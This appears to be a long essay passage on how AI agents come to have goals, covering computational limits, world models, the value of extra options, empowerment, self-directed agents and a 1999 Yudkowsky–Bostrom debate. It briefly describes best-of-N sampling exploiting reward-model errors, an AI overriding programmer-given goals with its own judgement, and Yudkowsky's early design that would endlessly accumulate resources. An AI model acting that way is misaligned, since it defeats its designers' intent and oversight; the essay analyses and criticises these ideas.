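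Armstrong is more accepting of impossible goals. He thinks an agent could aim to disprove *modus ponens*, the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B", within classical logic. It would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Success may be impossible, but the agent would still know what to work on, whereas nobody would know where to start with the apples.

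An agent can also lack the computation to pursue ordinary goals. Suppose the paperclip agent runs many factories and chooses a production method with uncertain output for each. If it wants the highest average output, it can pick the best method for each factory separately. But if each extra paperclip matters less to it than the one before, it prefers a steady total to a gamble. Whether it should use a risky method at one factory then depends on whether output at the others is likely to be low at the same time. It therefore has to compare combinations of methods, and with two methods at each of 50 factories, there are about a quadrillion combinations.

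Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves a result about goals that treat the separate choices alike, as this one treats factories. Unless such a goal splits into a sum with one term for each choice, no efficient algorithm can find the best combination in every case. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check. In Camara's example, an investor who cares about total income can make the best choice efficiently in every case only if the investor is indifferent to risk.

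An agent can still do reasonably well. For many goals of this kind, Camara finds efficient shortcuts that guarantee a fixed share of the best possible payoff, such as half or two-thirds. But an agent that uses them makes choices that no consistent decision-maker of economic theory would make. If its choices had to be consistent as well as quick to compute, it could not guarantee itself any fixed share of the best payoff (on a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP). For some goals, then, a bounded agent does better by being inconsistent, which counts against Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems will behave more and more like consistent decision-makers.

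Some limits come from an agent's design, and extra capacity does not remove them. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Such an agent could want its camera to show diamonds, but making it want actual diamonds would not be easy. A larger memory would not change this. The limit does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible design could have the goal.

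### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

An agent can also fail at a simple, tractable goal because it does not know how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one.

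The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent can reach any state from any other, always sees which state it is in, and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent.

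The proof uses either-or goals to find out what the agent has learned. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a piece of wire on 70 per cent of tries, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways: press a left button and then succeed at most 50 times in 100 tries, or press a right button and then succeed more than 50 times. A capable robot presses the right button. As the observer raises the threshold from 50, the robot keeps pressing the right button until the threshold reaches about 70, and then switches to the left. The observer can infer the gripper's success rate from this switch, so the robot must contain information about that rate.

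Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the estimate that the observer can extract. Richens and colleagues show that

$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 yields an estimate within 0.065 of it. If the agent's chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible, the error bound rises to 0.205. The bound falls to 0.02 if an equally poor agent can handle goals of depth 10,001. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to carry out long plans, even if it performs far below the best possible level.

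The demand for accuracy is weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent at depth 101 could be off by 0.0045 in its estimate of the probability, so it might treat the event as impossible. The demand disappears for an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is perfect at such goals whatever the probability is, so the probability can't be inferred from its behaviour.

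The method was also tested on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem is about which goals an agent can achieve. If an agent cannot learn or store a good model of its environment, it cannot be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks there. A full model of even the small test environment is a table of 2,000 probabilities, and the table grows with the square of the number of states. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof requires competence at only *n* fairly simple goals, and that the resulting knowledge is in principle enough to plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment, including goals the agent never trained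 on. An agent that gets better at a few goals could therefore become able to achieve many others, provided it can also do the planning.

The theorem is less informative about which goals an agent can represent, because it assumes the list of states is given. An agent in the real world has to come up with its own categories. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model. The agent may not use the model to plan, and they make no claim about what it "knows" in any deeper sense.

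*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and to worlds they see only in part, as long as the failure rate is below one half. In a partly hidden world, an agent can achieve the goals used in the proof by moving mostly at random after its first choice, and may never find out that it has succeeded. If its goals concerned only what it observes, it might not need to know the world at all. For example, an agent that sees the same thing in every state can do as well as possible at such goals without knowing which state it is in. How much an agent needs to know therefore depends on whether its goals are about the world or about its own observations.

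*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* gives a looser, biological description of such limits. It classifies living things by how far back they can remember, how far ahead they can predict, and how far away they can sense and act. Together these ranges form an organism's "cognitive light cone", which sets the scale of its goals. Anything outside the cone is mentally inaccessible to the organism. This scheme for comparing organisms and machines does not prove that they have such limits, but it includes a restriction that counting bits leaves out. An animal that cannot represent next year cannot aim to have food then, however simple that goal is.

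### Having a goal without understanding it

One reply is that an agent can have a goal it doesn't understand, as long as it can describe it. An agent could adopt the goal "Do whatever the best moral theory recommends" without knowing which theory is best. It could also aim for the top outcome on a list in a sealed envelope. If the list ranks twenty outcomes, the envelope holds the 62 bits needed to store the ranking, and the agent needs only enough memory to identify the envelope.

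A goal held by description can guide some choices immediately. The agent has reason to protect the envelope, to open it, and to avoid ruling out any of the twenty outcomes before then. But it can't choose between the outcomes until it learns what is on the list and has the concepts to understand it. If the top item is "keep your promises", an agent with no concept of a promise can't apply it. The agent could give the list to a trusted adviser and follow instructions, but then the adviser would need the concepts the agent lacks.

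An agent also needs concepts to form a description, and a thermostat cannot represent an envelope, let alone a moral theory. The counting argument still applies within any one world, because an agent with room for only 21 bits of description can point to at most 2,097,152 different goals. Even so, the reply refutes the strongest version of the claim, that an agent can have only goals whose content it already grasps, because people often aim at things they can't yet specify, such as the cure for a disease.

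### Limits of cost and limits of kind

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, raises a broader objection in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. He argues that human brains, like ordinary computers, can run any computable program, limited only by speed and memory. People can overcome those limits by adding hardware. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch applies this even to abilities that seem to need a special kind of brain. If someone were born without the part of the brain that makes love possible, a device that computed the same signals could take its place.

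On this view, people could eventually represent any goal that a superintelligence could. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, he thinks the suggestion amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

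Deutsch's argument is a good answer to the idea that each mind has a fixed range of goals. But it covers only what is computable, so it offers no way to pursue a goal that depends on knowing, for every possible program, whether the program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. Deutsch himself says that some route-planning problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve.

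When a goal requires that much computation, it makes little practical difference whether we call the limit one of resources or of kind. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Both are just reading, but the gap is so vast that he thinks we have to treat it as qualitative. His example is searching for a mathematical proof by checking every string of 1,000 bits. A simple program could do this in principle, but the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before it finished. Adding hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times faster could check strings only about ten bits longer in the same time. A better algorithm might help enormously, if one exists.

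Several participants in the online discussion object that computing something is not the same as understanding it. One points out that a kindergartner could learn to carry out every basic step of a computation about semiconductors without knowing what the steps were for. If the child forgot a step, they couldn't work it out again and might not notice it was missing. The participant accepts that a mind with enough added hardware could come to understand anything, but does not accept that it could then explain everything to its earlier self.

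Deutsch may be right that an agent could eventually represent any computable goal, but the agent has to use the concepts it has now to decide whether to enhance itself. It can want "whatever goals I would understand with a better mind" only under that description, and it cannot yet compare those goals with one another.

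## How a wider choice of intermediate goals serves a fixed final goal

An agent may have good reason to widen the range of goals it can represent, even though it cannot compare goals it does not yet understand, because new intermediate goals can give it more ways to reach the same final goal. For example, an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips can aim to find a cheaper alloy once it learns what an alloy is, and can aim to license a better wire-bending machine once it learns what a patent is.

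### The best of a larger set

Suppose an agent picks the best plan from a set *A*. It then learns some new concepts and can choose from a larger set *B*, which contains every plan in *A* and some others. If *v* is the value of a plan by the agent's own standards, then

$$\max_{b\in B} v(b)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in A} v(a)$$

The agent can always fall back on its old favourite, which is the same reasoning that supports Good's theorem about free information.

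How much the agent gains depends on what the new plans are like. Suppose the plans have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that plans of this kind can achieve. One plan is worth 0.5 on average. The values of *n* plans divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the best plan, one gap below the top, is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The best of four plans therefore averages 0.8, and the best of nine averages 0.9. In *The Economics of Information*, the economist George Stigler (1961) uses the mirror image of this result for shoppers, noting that if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of *n* quotes averages 1/(*n* + 1).

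An agent can do this calculation before it knows what the new plans are, because it needs only a rough idea of how good such plans tend to be, perhaps from experience with earlier ones. In this example, a second plan adds 0.17 on average and a tenth adds only 0.009.

The gains shrink quickly because each new plan is of the same kind as the earlier ones. A new concept may make possible plans that are better than any the agent could have had before. If the tenth plan could be worth anything from 0 to 2, it adds 0.30 on average, over thirty times as much as a tenth plan of the old kind. But a plan that is nearly a copy of an old one adds almost nothing. By this argument, an agent has more reason to learn new concepts than to list more plans using the concepts it has.

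### Paying to search

Devising and checking a plan takes time and energy. Stigler's rule for shoppers is to keep collecting quotes until the expected saving from one more no longer covers the cost of getting it. If working out each of the evenly spread plans reduces the net value by 0.01, the agent should consider nine, for a net 0.81. If each reduces it by 0.1, the agent should consider only two, for a net 0.47, and it gains nothing from being able to devise a third.

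An agent does better if it can decide after examining each plan whether to examine another. Martin Weitzman found the best rule for doing this in 1979, for independent options with known odds, and *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) summarises it. The agent gives each unexamined option a reservation value, which is how good its best option so far must be before examining the new one stops being worthwhile. It examines options in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops when its best option so far beats the reservation values of all the rest. Suppose there is an unlimited supply of plans with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and examining each one takes 0.01 off the agent's payoff. Every plan then has a reservation value of 0.86, and the agent examines about seven plans on average, for an average payoff of 0.86 after the deductions.

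Extra options don't harm an agent that follows Weitzman's rule, because it can ignore them. Auster and Che study an agent that doesn't know the odds and tries to keep its greatest possible regret small. Its regret is the difference between what it gets and what it would have got if it had known everything from the start. Each option is a box that contains either a prize or nothing, and in the agent's worst case, at most one box contains a prize.

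Suppose a prize is worth 100 and each box costs 10 to open. If one of five boxes contains the prize, finding it takes three tries on average and nets 70. If one of 20 boxes contains it, finding it takes 10.5 tries on average, which cost more than the prize is worth. Auster and Che show that adding boxes makes the agent less willing to start searching, as long as the new boxes are no cheaper to open than the cheapest old one. They suggest this could explain why shoppers in a well-known experiment were less likely to buy jam when they saw 24 varieties than when they saw 6. A recommendation about where to start reduces the problem. An agent that assigns probabilities to its options avoids it, but those probabilities may be poor guesses when the options are unfamiliar.

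### Misjudging the plans

A larger set is also less valuable if the agent judges its plans with error. Suppose the yields of possible plans follow a bell curve, with an average of 1,000 paperclips and a standard deviation of 100, and that the agent's estimates contain errors of the same size. According to a formula in *Decision System Engineering* by Arbuzov (2026), the plan with the highest estimate will fall short of that estimate by an average of

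$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\;m_N$$

Here *V* is the variance of the errors, and *λ* is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between plans (one half in this example). The last term, *m_N*, is the average value of the highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Plans considered | Average yield with perfect judgement | Average yield with noisy estimates | Yield the agent expects |
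|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,056 | 1,040 | 1,080 |
| 4 | 1,103 | 1,073 | 1,146 |
| 10 | 1,154 | 1,109 | 1,218 |

The last column is for an agent that takes the winning estimate at face value. With only one plan, the estimate is right on average, but with ten, the errors reduce the gain from 154 paperclips to 109, and the agent expects twice as much as it gets. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this disappointment occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours plans whose estimates happen to be too high. They recommend correcting the estimates using Bayesian methods, which here means moving each one toward the average for such plans.

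The larger set still helps in this example because the estimates are all equally noisy. It can do harm when the new plans are harder to judge than the old ones. Suppose the agent knows that a familiar plan will yield 1,000 paperclips, and then thinks of ten new plans that would each yield 900. If its estimates of the new plans have a typical error of 100, at least one will look better than the old plan 82 per cent of the time. An agent that trusts these estimates will usually choose a worse plan, and will end up with 918 paperclips on average instead of 1,000. If it knew that plans of the new kind usually yield about 900, it could correct its estimates and keep the old plan.

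Language models can have a similar problem. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model writes *N* answers, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large *N* can make the results worse, because the search finds answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that the method is optimal under a different measure of the reward model's error, but agrees that a large *N* is dangerous. It proposes a penalty for answers that the language model was unlikely to write.

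An agent with many skills also has to notice which one it needs. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, gave language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a library of written procedures for specialised tasks. The models saw only a name and a short description of each procedure until they opened it. When the library grew from one procedure to ten, the models, especially the weaker ones, opened the right procedure less often, but further growth to 30 made little difference. In most of these failures, the model opened no procedure at all. When models opened the right procedure but followed it badly, they did worse on the task than without a library.

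*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested older models from the GPT-4o family with libraries of 5 to 200 skills. The models chose skills accurately until the library reached a certain size, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Similar skills were a major source of confusion, and sorting skills into categories helped, so a wider repertoire is worth more to an agent that can organise it.

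### Preparing for unknown tasks

An agent may also have to prepare before it knows which task it will face. Suppose the paperclip agent is equally likely to receive an order for wire clips or one for plastic clips, and filling either is worth 10. Being able to make only one kind is worth 5 on average, while being able to make both is worth 10. The second ability therefore adds 5, even though the agent won't use it half the time.

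The economist David Kreps gave a general account of such cases. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers someone who chooses between sets of opportunities and will later pick one thing from the chosen set. People who already know what they will want should value two sets combined no more highly than the better of the two. But someone may value the combined set more than either set alone, as the paperclip agent does when it values two abilities at 10 and each one separately at 5. Kreps shows how to interpret such a person as being uncertain about their future tastes. With known probabilities, the value of a set *A* is

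$$V(A)=\sum_s p_s\,\max_{a\in A}u_s(a)$$

where *p_s* is the probability of a future situation *s*, and *u_s(a)* is what option *a* would be worth in it. The same sum applies to an agent whose tastes are fixed but who doesn't know which task will serve them. (Uncertainty about final goals is a separate reason to want flexibility.)

Whether the agent should prepare for both orders depends on what the skills cost and when it can learn them. Suppose each skill costs 3. If the agent must learn in advance, learning both nets 4 and learning one nets 2. But if the wire order has a 90 per cent chance, the second skill adds only 1, which is less than it costs. If the agent can wait to learn the skill until the order arrives, it nets 7. So an agent that can learn quickly has less reason to collect skills in advance, though uncertainty about future tasks gives it a good reason to want to learn quickly.

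### Empowerment

Another approach measures an agent's options without asking what they are for. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the amount of control over the world that an agent has and can perceive. They were looking for a quantity that would be useful to any creature, whatever its particular needs. Their advice to an agent was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In symbols, empowerment over *n* steps is

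$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n})$$

Here *Aⁿ* is a sequence of *n* actions and *S* is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much can be learned about the actions from the sensor reading. Empowerment is the highest value of *I* across all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably produce either of two readings has one bit.

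Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that it can push adds more outcomes, because the agent can also affect where the box ends up. Near the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 outcomes. But if the agent can't sense the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits, even though it can push the box just as well. A new way of perceiving the world can therefore give an agent more options without making it stronger.

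A poor world model limits what the agent can do with its options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Suppose the agent on the grid can see the box but wrongly believes it is bolted to the floor. The agent could bring about as many as 221 outcomes but believes it has no more than 61, so it won't plan for the rest. If the box were bolted down and the agent believed it was loose, the agent would make plans that depend on moving it. The work of Richens and colleagues suggests that such errors matter most in long plans, which require an accurate model. *Active Inference* also finds that an agent that explores to improve its beliefs gains subjective empowerment, even if empowerment isn't one of its objectives.

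Empowerment counts every distinguishable future equally, which makes it a poor measure of usefulness to an agent with a fixed goal. All 221 outcomes on the grid might contain the same number of paperclips. More empowerment helps a paperclip agent only if some of the additional futures contain more paperclips. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes an imaginary animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light that it can see. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash had no other use. A later measure, the POWER of Turner and colleagues, instead averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals.

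### Agents that set their own goals

Some researchers build agents that choose their own goals, called autotelic agents. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how they usually work. The agent picks a goal from those it can represent, tries to achieve it and scores the attempt. It then updates its behaviour and its representation of goals. It can also learn from a failure by treating the attempt as practice for a different goal.

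Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, tested whether a wider range of goals helps such an agent learn. Their agent, IMAGINE, controls a hand in a simple two-dimensional world. It can pick up objects and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. A program playing the role of a parent describes what the agent has achieved, and the agent adopts these descriptions as goals. It also invents goals by swapping words. If it knows "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree", it can come up with "grow green tree".

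The researchers tested the agents on those of the 256 achievable goals that the program had never described. Agents that had imagined new goals succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts, compared with 51 per cent for agents that hadn't. For example, the program never mentioned that plants could grow. The agents first treated plants like animals and brought them food as often as water, but only water works. Once they began practising imagined goals, they brought water more often.

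A wider range of goals led to more skills only when enough of the goals were achievable and the agent could apply what it learned about one object to another. Using random strings of words as goals gave no significant improvement on the test goals, and neither did a set of imagined goals with too many impossible ones. When the agent's controller processed the whole scene at once, instead of object by object, the success rate was 15 per cent with imagined goals and 17 per cent without them.

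As goals become more complicated, an agent that learns each one from scratch can stop making progress. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed to avoid this in the computer game Crafter. A language model breaks a goal into subgoals, and a smaller controller carries them out. Once the controller has mastered a goal, the language model can use it as a single step in later plans. For instance, if the controller has learned to make a pickaxe, the language model can plan to mine iron without working out every movement again. The language model can choose only subgoals the controller is likely to achieve, which keeps the larger set manageable.

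Language models can already describe a vast range of goals, so their harder problem may be choosing which to pursue. Nachkov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, set up a language-model agent to propose its own tasks and keep a record of its work in files. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that several models chose their goals differently from people in a simple experiment, so designers can't assume that a model will practise what a person would.

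In all of these systems, the designers chose to widen the agent's goals. Colas and colleagues wrote the rule for swapping words, Carta and colleagues started from a ready-made set of goals, and Nachkov's agent proposed tasks because its program included a step for it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier self-directed agents in general, whose designers still supplied a signal or generator that defined progress, such as a reward for novelty. Once imagination was switched on, IMAGINE drew about half of its practice goals from those it had imagined, whether or not they were helping. It never had to decide whether imagining more goals was worth the effort, as a paperclip agent would have to.

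## Agents that do not yet know their final goals

An agent that wants paperclips can use extra intelligence only as a means to paperclips, but an agent that doesn't know its final goal might want intelligence to find out what that goal is. In the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that any sufficiently intelligent machine would seek intelligence for this reason, even if it started with no goals at all. He later rejected this argument. A weaker version still holds, but only for agents that already care what their final goal is.

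### Goals from a blank slate

In February 1999 Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued on an email list about what fundamental values people should give to posthumans, beings far more capable than humans. Bostrom held that, by definition, a being does not want to change its fundamental values. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, answered that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with. He argued that choice depends on differences in desirability, as a heat engine depends on a difference in temperature, and that some difference always remains because nobody is certain that all goals are equally worthless.

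Bostrom asked what he could possibly mean. The next day Yudkowsky sent a derivation for an AI that begins as a blank slate. In plain words, it runs as follows:

1. Either some goal has value or no goal does.
2. If no goal has value, all choices are equally good.
3. A case in which all choices are equally good can't favour one choice over another, so it cancels out of the comparison.
4. The AI can therefore act as if some goal G has value, without believing that one does and without knowing what G is.
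5. Thinking about a goal helps to achieve it.
6. So the AI has a reason to think about G.

The cancelling in the third step is simple algebra. Let *p* be the probability that some goal has value, and let *V(a)* be the expected value of act *a* if one does. If none does, every act is worth zero. The difference between two acts is then

$$EV(a)-EV(b)=p\,[V(a)-V(b)]$$

As long as *p* is above zero, its size doesn't affect which act is better, so an AI that put the chance at one in a million would choose the same act as if it were certain.

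Yudkowsky thought the AI could go further than "think about G". He thought joy was more likely to be good than pain, and higher intelligence more likely to lead to the best future. He also thought the argument would undermine goals that programmers had built in. An AI with the goal of making humans happy would know its programmers had put it there, would judge the goal's worth for itself, and would almost certainly end up with slightly different priorities. He preferred to leave out initial goals and explain to the AI why some actions were better than others.

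### Where the derivation fails

An AI with no goals seems to have no reason to run this calculation or act on the result. A list of expected values has no effect unless the AI is disposed to pick the option with the highest value. Yudkowsky insisted that he could write an AI that worked without initial goals, because its choices would follow from its knowledge and reasoning. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful by definition. Even a military commander who feels nothing needs to know that the aim is to defeat the enemy.

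Yudkowsky was probably right that a programmer could leave out anything labelled "goal". But a program that always acts on its best estimate of what has value behaves just like one whose final goal is to do whatever has value, so in effect it has a goal from the start. Yudkowsky later agreed. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he denies that any series of justifications could start from nothing and persuade "a perfect emptiness".

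The fifth step is also doubtful, because the unknown goal might forbid thinking. In his reply to the derivation, Bostrom (1999) pointed out that if we know nothing about objective values, searching for them might have hugely negative value. Suppose a year of searching is worth 10 if G favours it and −10 if G forbids it. If the AI has no reason to think either case more likely, the search is worth zero on average. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 10, the AI should not search.

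A defender of the derivation has a partial answer. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether a paperclip is worth 10 or −10, and thinks the two equally likely. Making one now is worth zero on average, but finding out first, and making it only if paperclips are good, is worth 5. So an AI that doesn't know whether to make paperclips or avoid them has a reason to think, provided that thinking can settle the question and is not itself forbidden.

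However, this answer depends on the AI having a way to find out. An AI with no idea what would count as evidence that paperclips are good has no reason to trust a long chain of reasoning over a coin toss, and if it does have some idea, it is no longer a blank slate. Yudkowsky's belief that joy is more likely to be good than pain is sensible for a human, but it doesn't follow from logic alone.

The cancelling step also fails once an agent wants something for its own sake. Even if nothing has objective value, a paperclip agent prefers a future with a million paperclips to one with none, so that case doesn't cancel out. Bostrom's other objection generalised this point. He argued that rationality means maximising expected utility according to one's present preferences. Somebody who has considered the long-term consequences and would still rather play the video game Duke Nukem than search for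 objective values is not irrational to play it, though the choice may not be noble.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about whether people ever choose new fundamental values. Yudkowsky thought they did whenever they changed religion. Bostrom accepted that fundamental values change, at puberty for instance, but denied that people change them by rational choice. He suspected that many professed values are closer to official policies, since few people would suffer torment and death for them. When two supposedly fundamental values conflict, a person has to settle on some weighting of the two, so Bostrom thought neither was fundamental by itself. Two days later, he wrote that someone who stops believing in healing crystals is correcting a mistake of fact, not changing a value.

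### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt came from a problem much like the paperclip agent's. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering in 2000 whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. One of them would presumably be Brian Atkins, who was paying for Yudkowsky's research. By the original argument, their wishes would carry no weight if life were meaningless, because nothing would. But people with such wishes would have good reason to oppose his project and support one that respected those wishes.

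He gave up the old view slowly. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in 2001 he still regarded deliberately giving an AI good values as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* gives his fullest account of the error and traces the argument back to 1997. He had thought of utility as stuff that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life contained none. But only differences in utility matter to a choice. If everything were equally meaningful, with every outcome worth 100, that case would drop out of the decision just as the meaningless one does.

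He had also assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it. His argument depended mostly on this assumption, which he had never stated. Even if some chain of logic compelled every possible mind to act in a certain way, a further argument would be needed to show that the act was right.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says he thinks his early AI design, so far as it was coherent at all, would have wiped out humanity if built and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as "computers without programs to run". An AI that treats every resource as useful for some unknown goal, and cannot recognise that goal, never has a reason to stop accumulating resources and start using them.

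### When finding out is worth the cost

A more realistic agent is unsure which of two goals is its own. Its designers set it up to want whichever product is named in a file, but the file is damaged, and the product is equally likely to be paperclips or staples. A production run is worth 10 if it makes the right product and nothing if it makes the wrong one, so acting now is worth 5 on average. Repairing the file first reduces the value by 1 but ensures that the agent makes the right product, for a net value of 9.

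The gain depends on how unsure the agent is. If it is 95 per cent confident that the goal in the file is "paperclips", acting now is worth 9.5, and repairing the file would leave it with less. The gain also shrinks if the agent's thinking is unreliable. If the agent can't repair the file but can spend 1 on becoming a better guesser, the enhancement is worthwhile only if it then guesses right more than 60 per cent of the time. This reason for seeking intelligence therefore has a limit. In this example, an agent that is more than 90 per cent sure of its goal should act without investigating further.

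The agent also needs an instruction to discover, since no amount of intelligence will find one in a blank file. Yudkowsky's cancelling step does work here for an agent that cares only about following the instruction, because if there is no instruction, nothing it does matters to it. But if the agent also cares about the electricity that the repair uses, trying to repair a blank file is a loss. If that electricity is worth 1 to the agent whether or not the file is blank, it should attempt the repair only if the chance that the file is blank is below 80 per cent.

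Finally, the agent must be disposed to defer to what it finds. For an agent that simply wants paperclips and comes across the same file, making paperclips at once is worth 10, while reading the file first is worth 9. If it reads the file and finds "staples", it learns something about its designers and goes on making paperclips, even though it may be just as intelligent and knowledgeable as the agent that defers.

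In a sense, the deferring agent has always had the final goal of doing what the instruction says, and learning what it says is a means to that goal. It is like an agent whose goal is the top item on a list in a sealed envelope. When Yudkowsky told Bostrom that his own fundamental value was now "do what is right", Bostrom called this "entirely vacuous", because it sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do". That complaint doesn't apply to the file, because the file determines what the agent should make. Whether it applies to "do what is right" depends on whether something similarly determines what is right.

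Bostrom later discussed a general design of this kind, based on a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. As Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, explains it, the AI considers every possible utility function and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. The expected value of an act is then

$$EU(a)=\sum_{w}\Pr(w\mid a)\sum_{U}\Pr(U\mid w)\,U(w)$$

where *w* is a way the world might turn out, and Pr(*U* | *w*) is the probability that *U* is the right utility function if the world is like that. A "value criterion" defines what "right" means. Petersen notes that this moves most of the difficulty back a step, since nobody knows how to write a detailed criterion or how the AI should update those probabilities. The calculation is also far too large to perform.

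The calculation also needs a common scale for comparing the two goals. The paperclip and staple runs were worth 10 each, but the file doesn't contain those values. If the right run of paperclips were worth only 1, the agent should make staples immediately, because acting now would still be worth 5 and repairing the file would leave 4.5. Whether more thinking is worthwhile can therefore depend on how much one goal counts relative to another, which the agent could not learn by investigating the file.

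### Goals that nobody has conceived

The agent with the damaged file can name both of its possible goals, but Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, considers values that people cannot yet name. He thinks there is a serious chance of "something very precious outside the human sphere", meaning outside the thoughts, feelings and ways of life that human bodies and brains allow. He takes this as a reason to develop the means to explore beyond that sphere, including greater intellectual capacity.

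The essay seems to conflict with his reply to Yudkowsky, but he adopts a theory of value, taken from the philosopher David Lewis, that supplies both a fact to discover and a reason to defer to it. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. You might therefore have values that you have never heard of. For example, someone who has never heard music might be the kind of person who would love it. A paperclip agent could also become fully acquainted with music, but if it still wanted to want only paperclips, it would have no new value to discover.

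Something horrible may also lie outside the human sphere. This matters more if looking changes the person who has to decide, because people who can look and then turn back can decline whatever they don't like. The philosopher L. A. Paul examined such choices in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, where she imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. Becoming a vampire would teach you something you could learn in no other way, and it would also change what you care about.

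Paul argues that you can't make this choice in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and assigning it a value, because you can't imagine one of them. It is also unclear whether your present or later preferences should count. She suggests basing the choice on whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks ordinary decision theory can handle the first problem if you treat the outcome's value as another uncertainty. Reports from people who have had the experience are then useful evidence.

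But such reports don't resolve the second difficulty. Suppose an upgrade would make a paperclip agent love chess and forget about paperclips. Every upgraded agent might sincerely report that chess is worth 100 to it and that it has no regrets. The agent should still refuse, given its present goal. A curious human may want to find out what they would come to love, but an agent that wants only paperclips has no such wish, so the reports give it no reason to upgrade.

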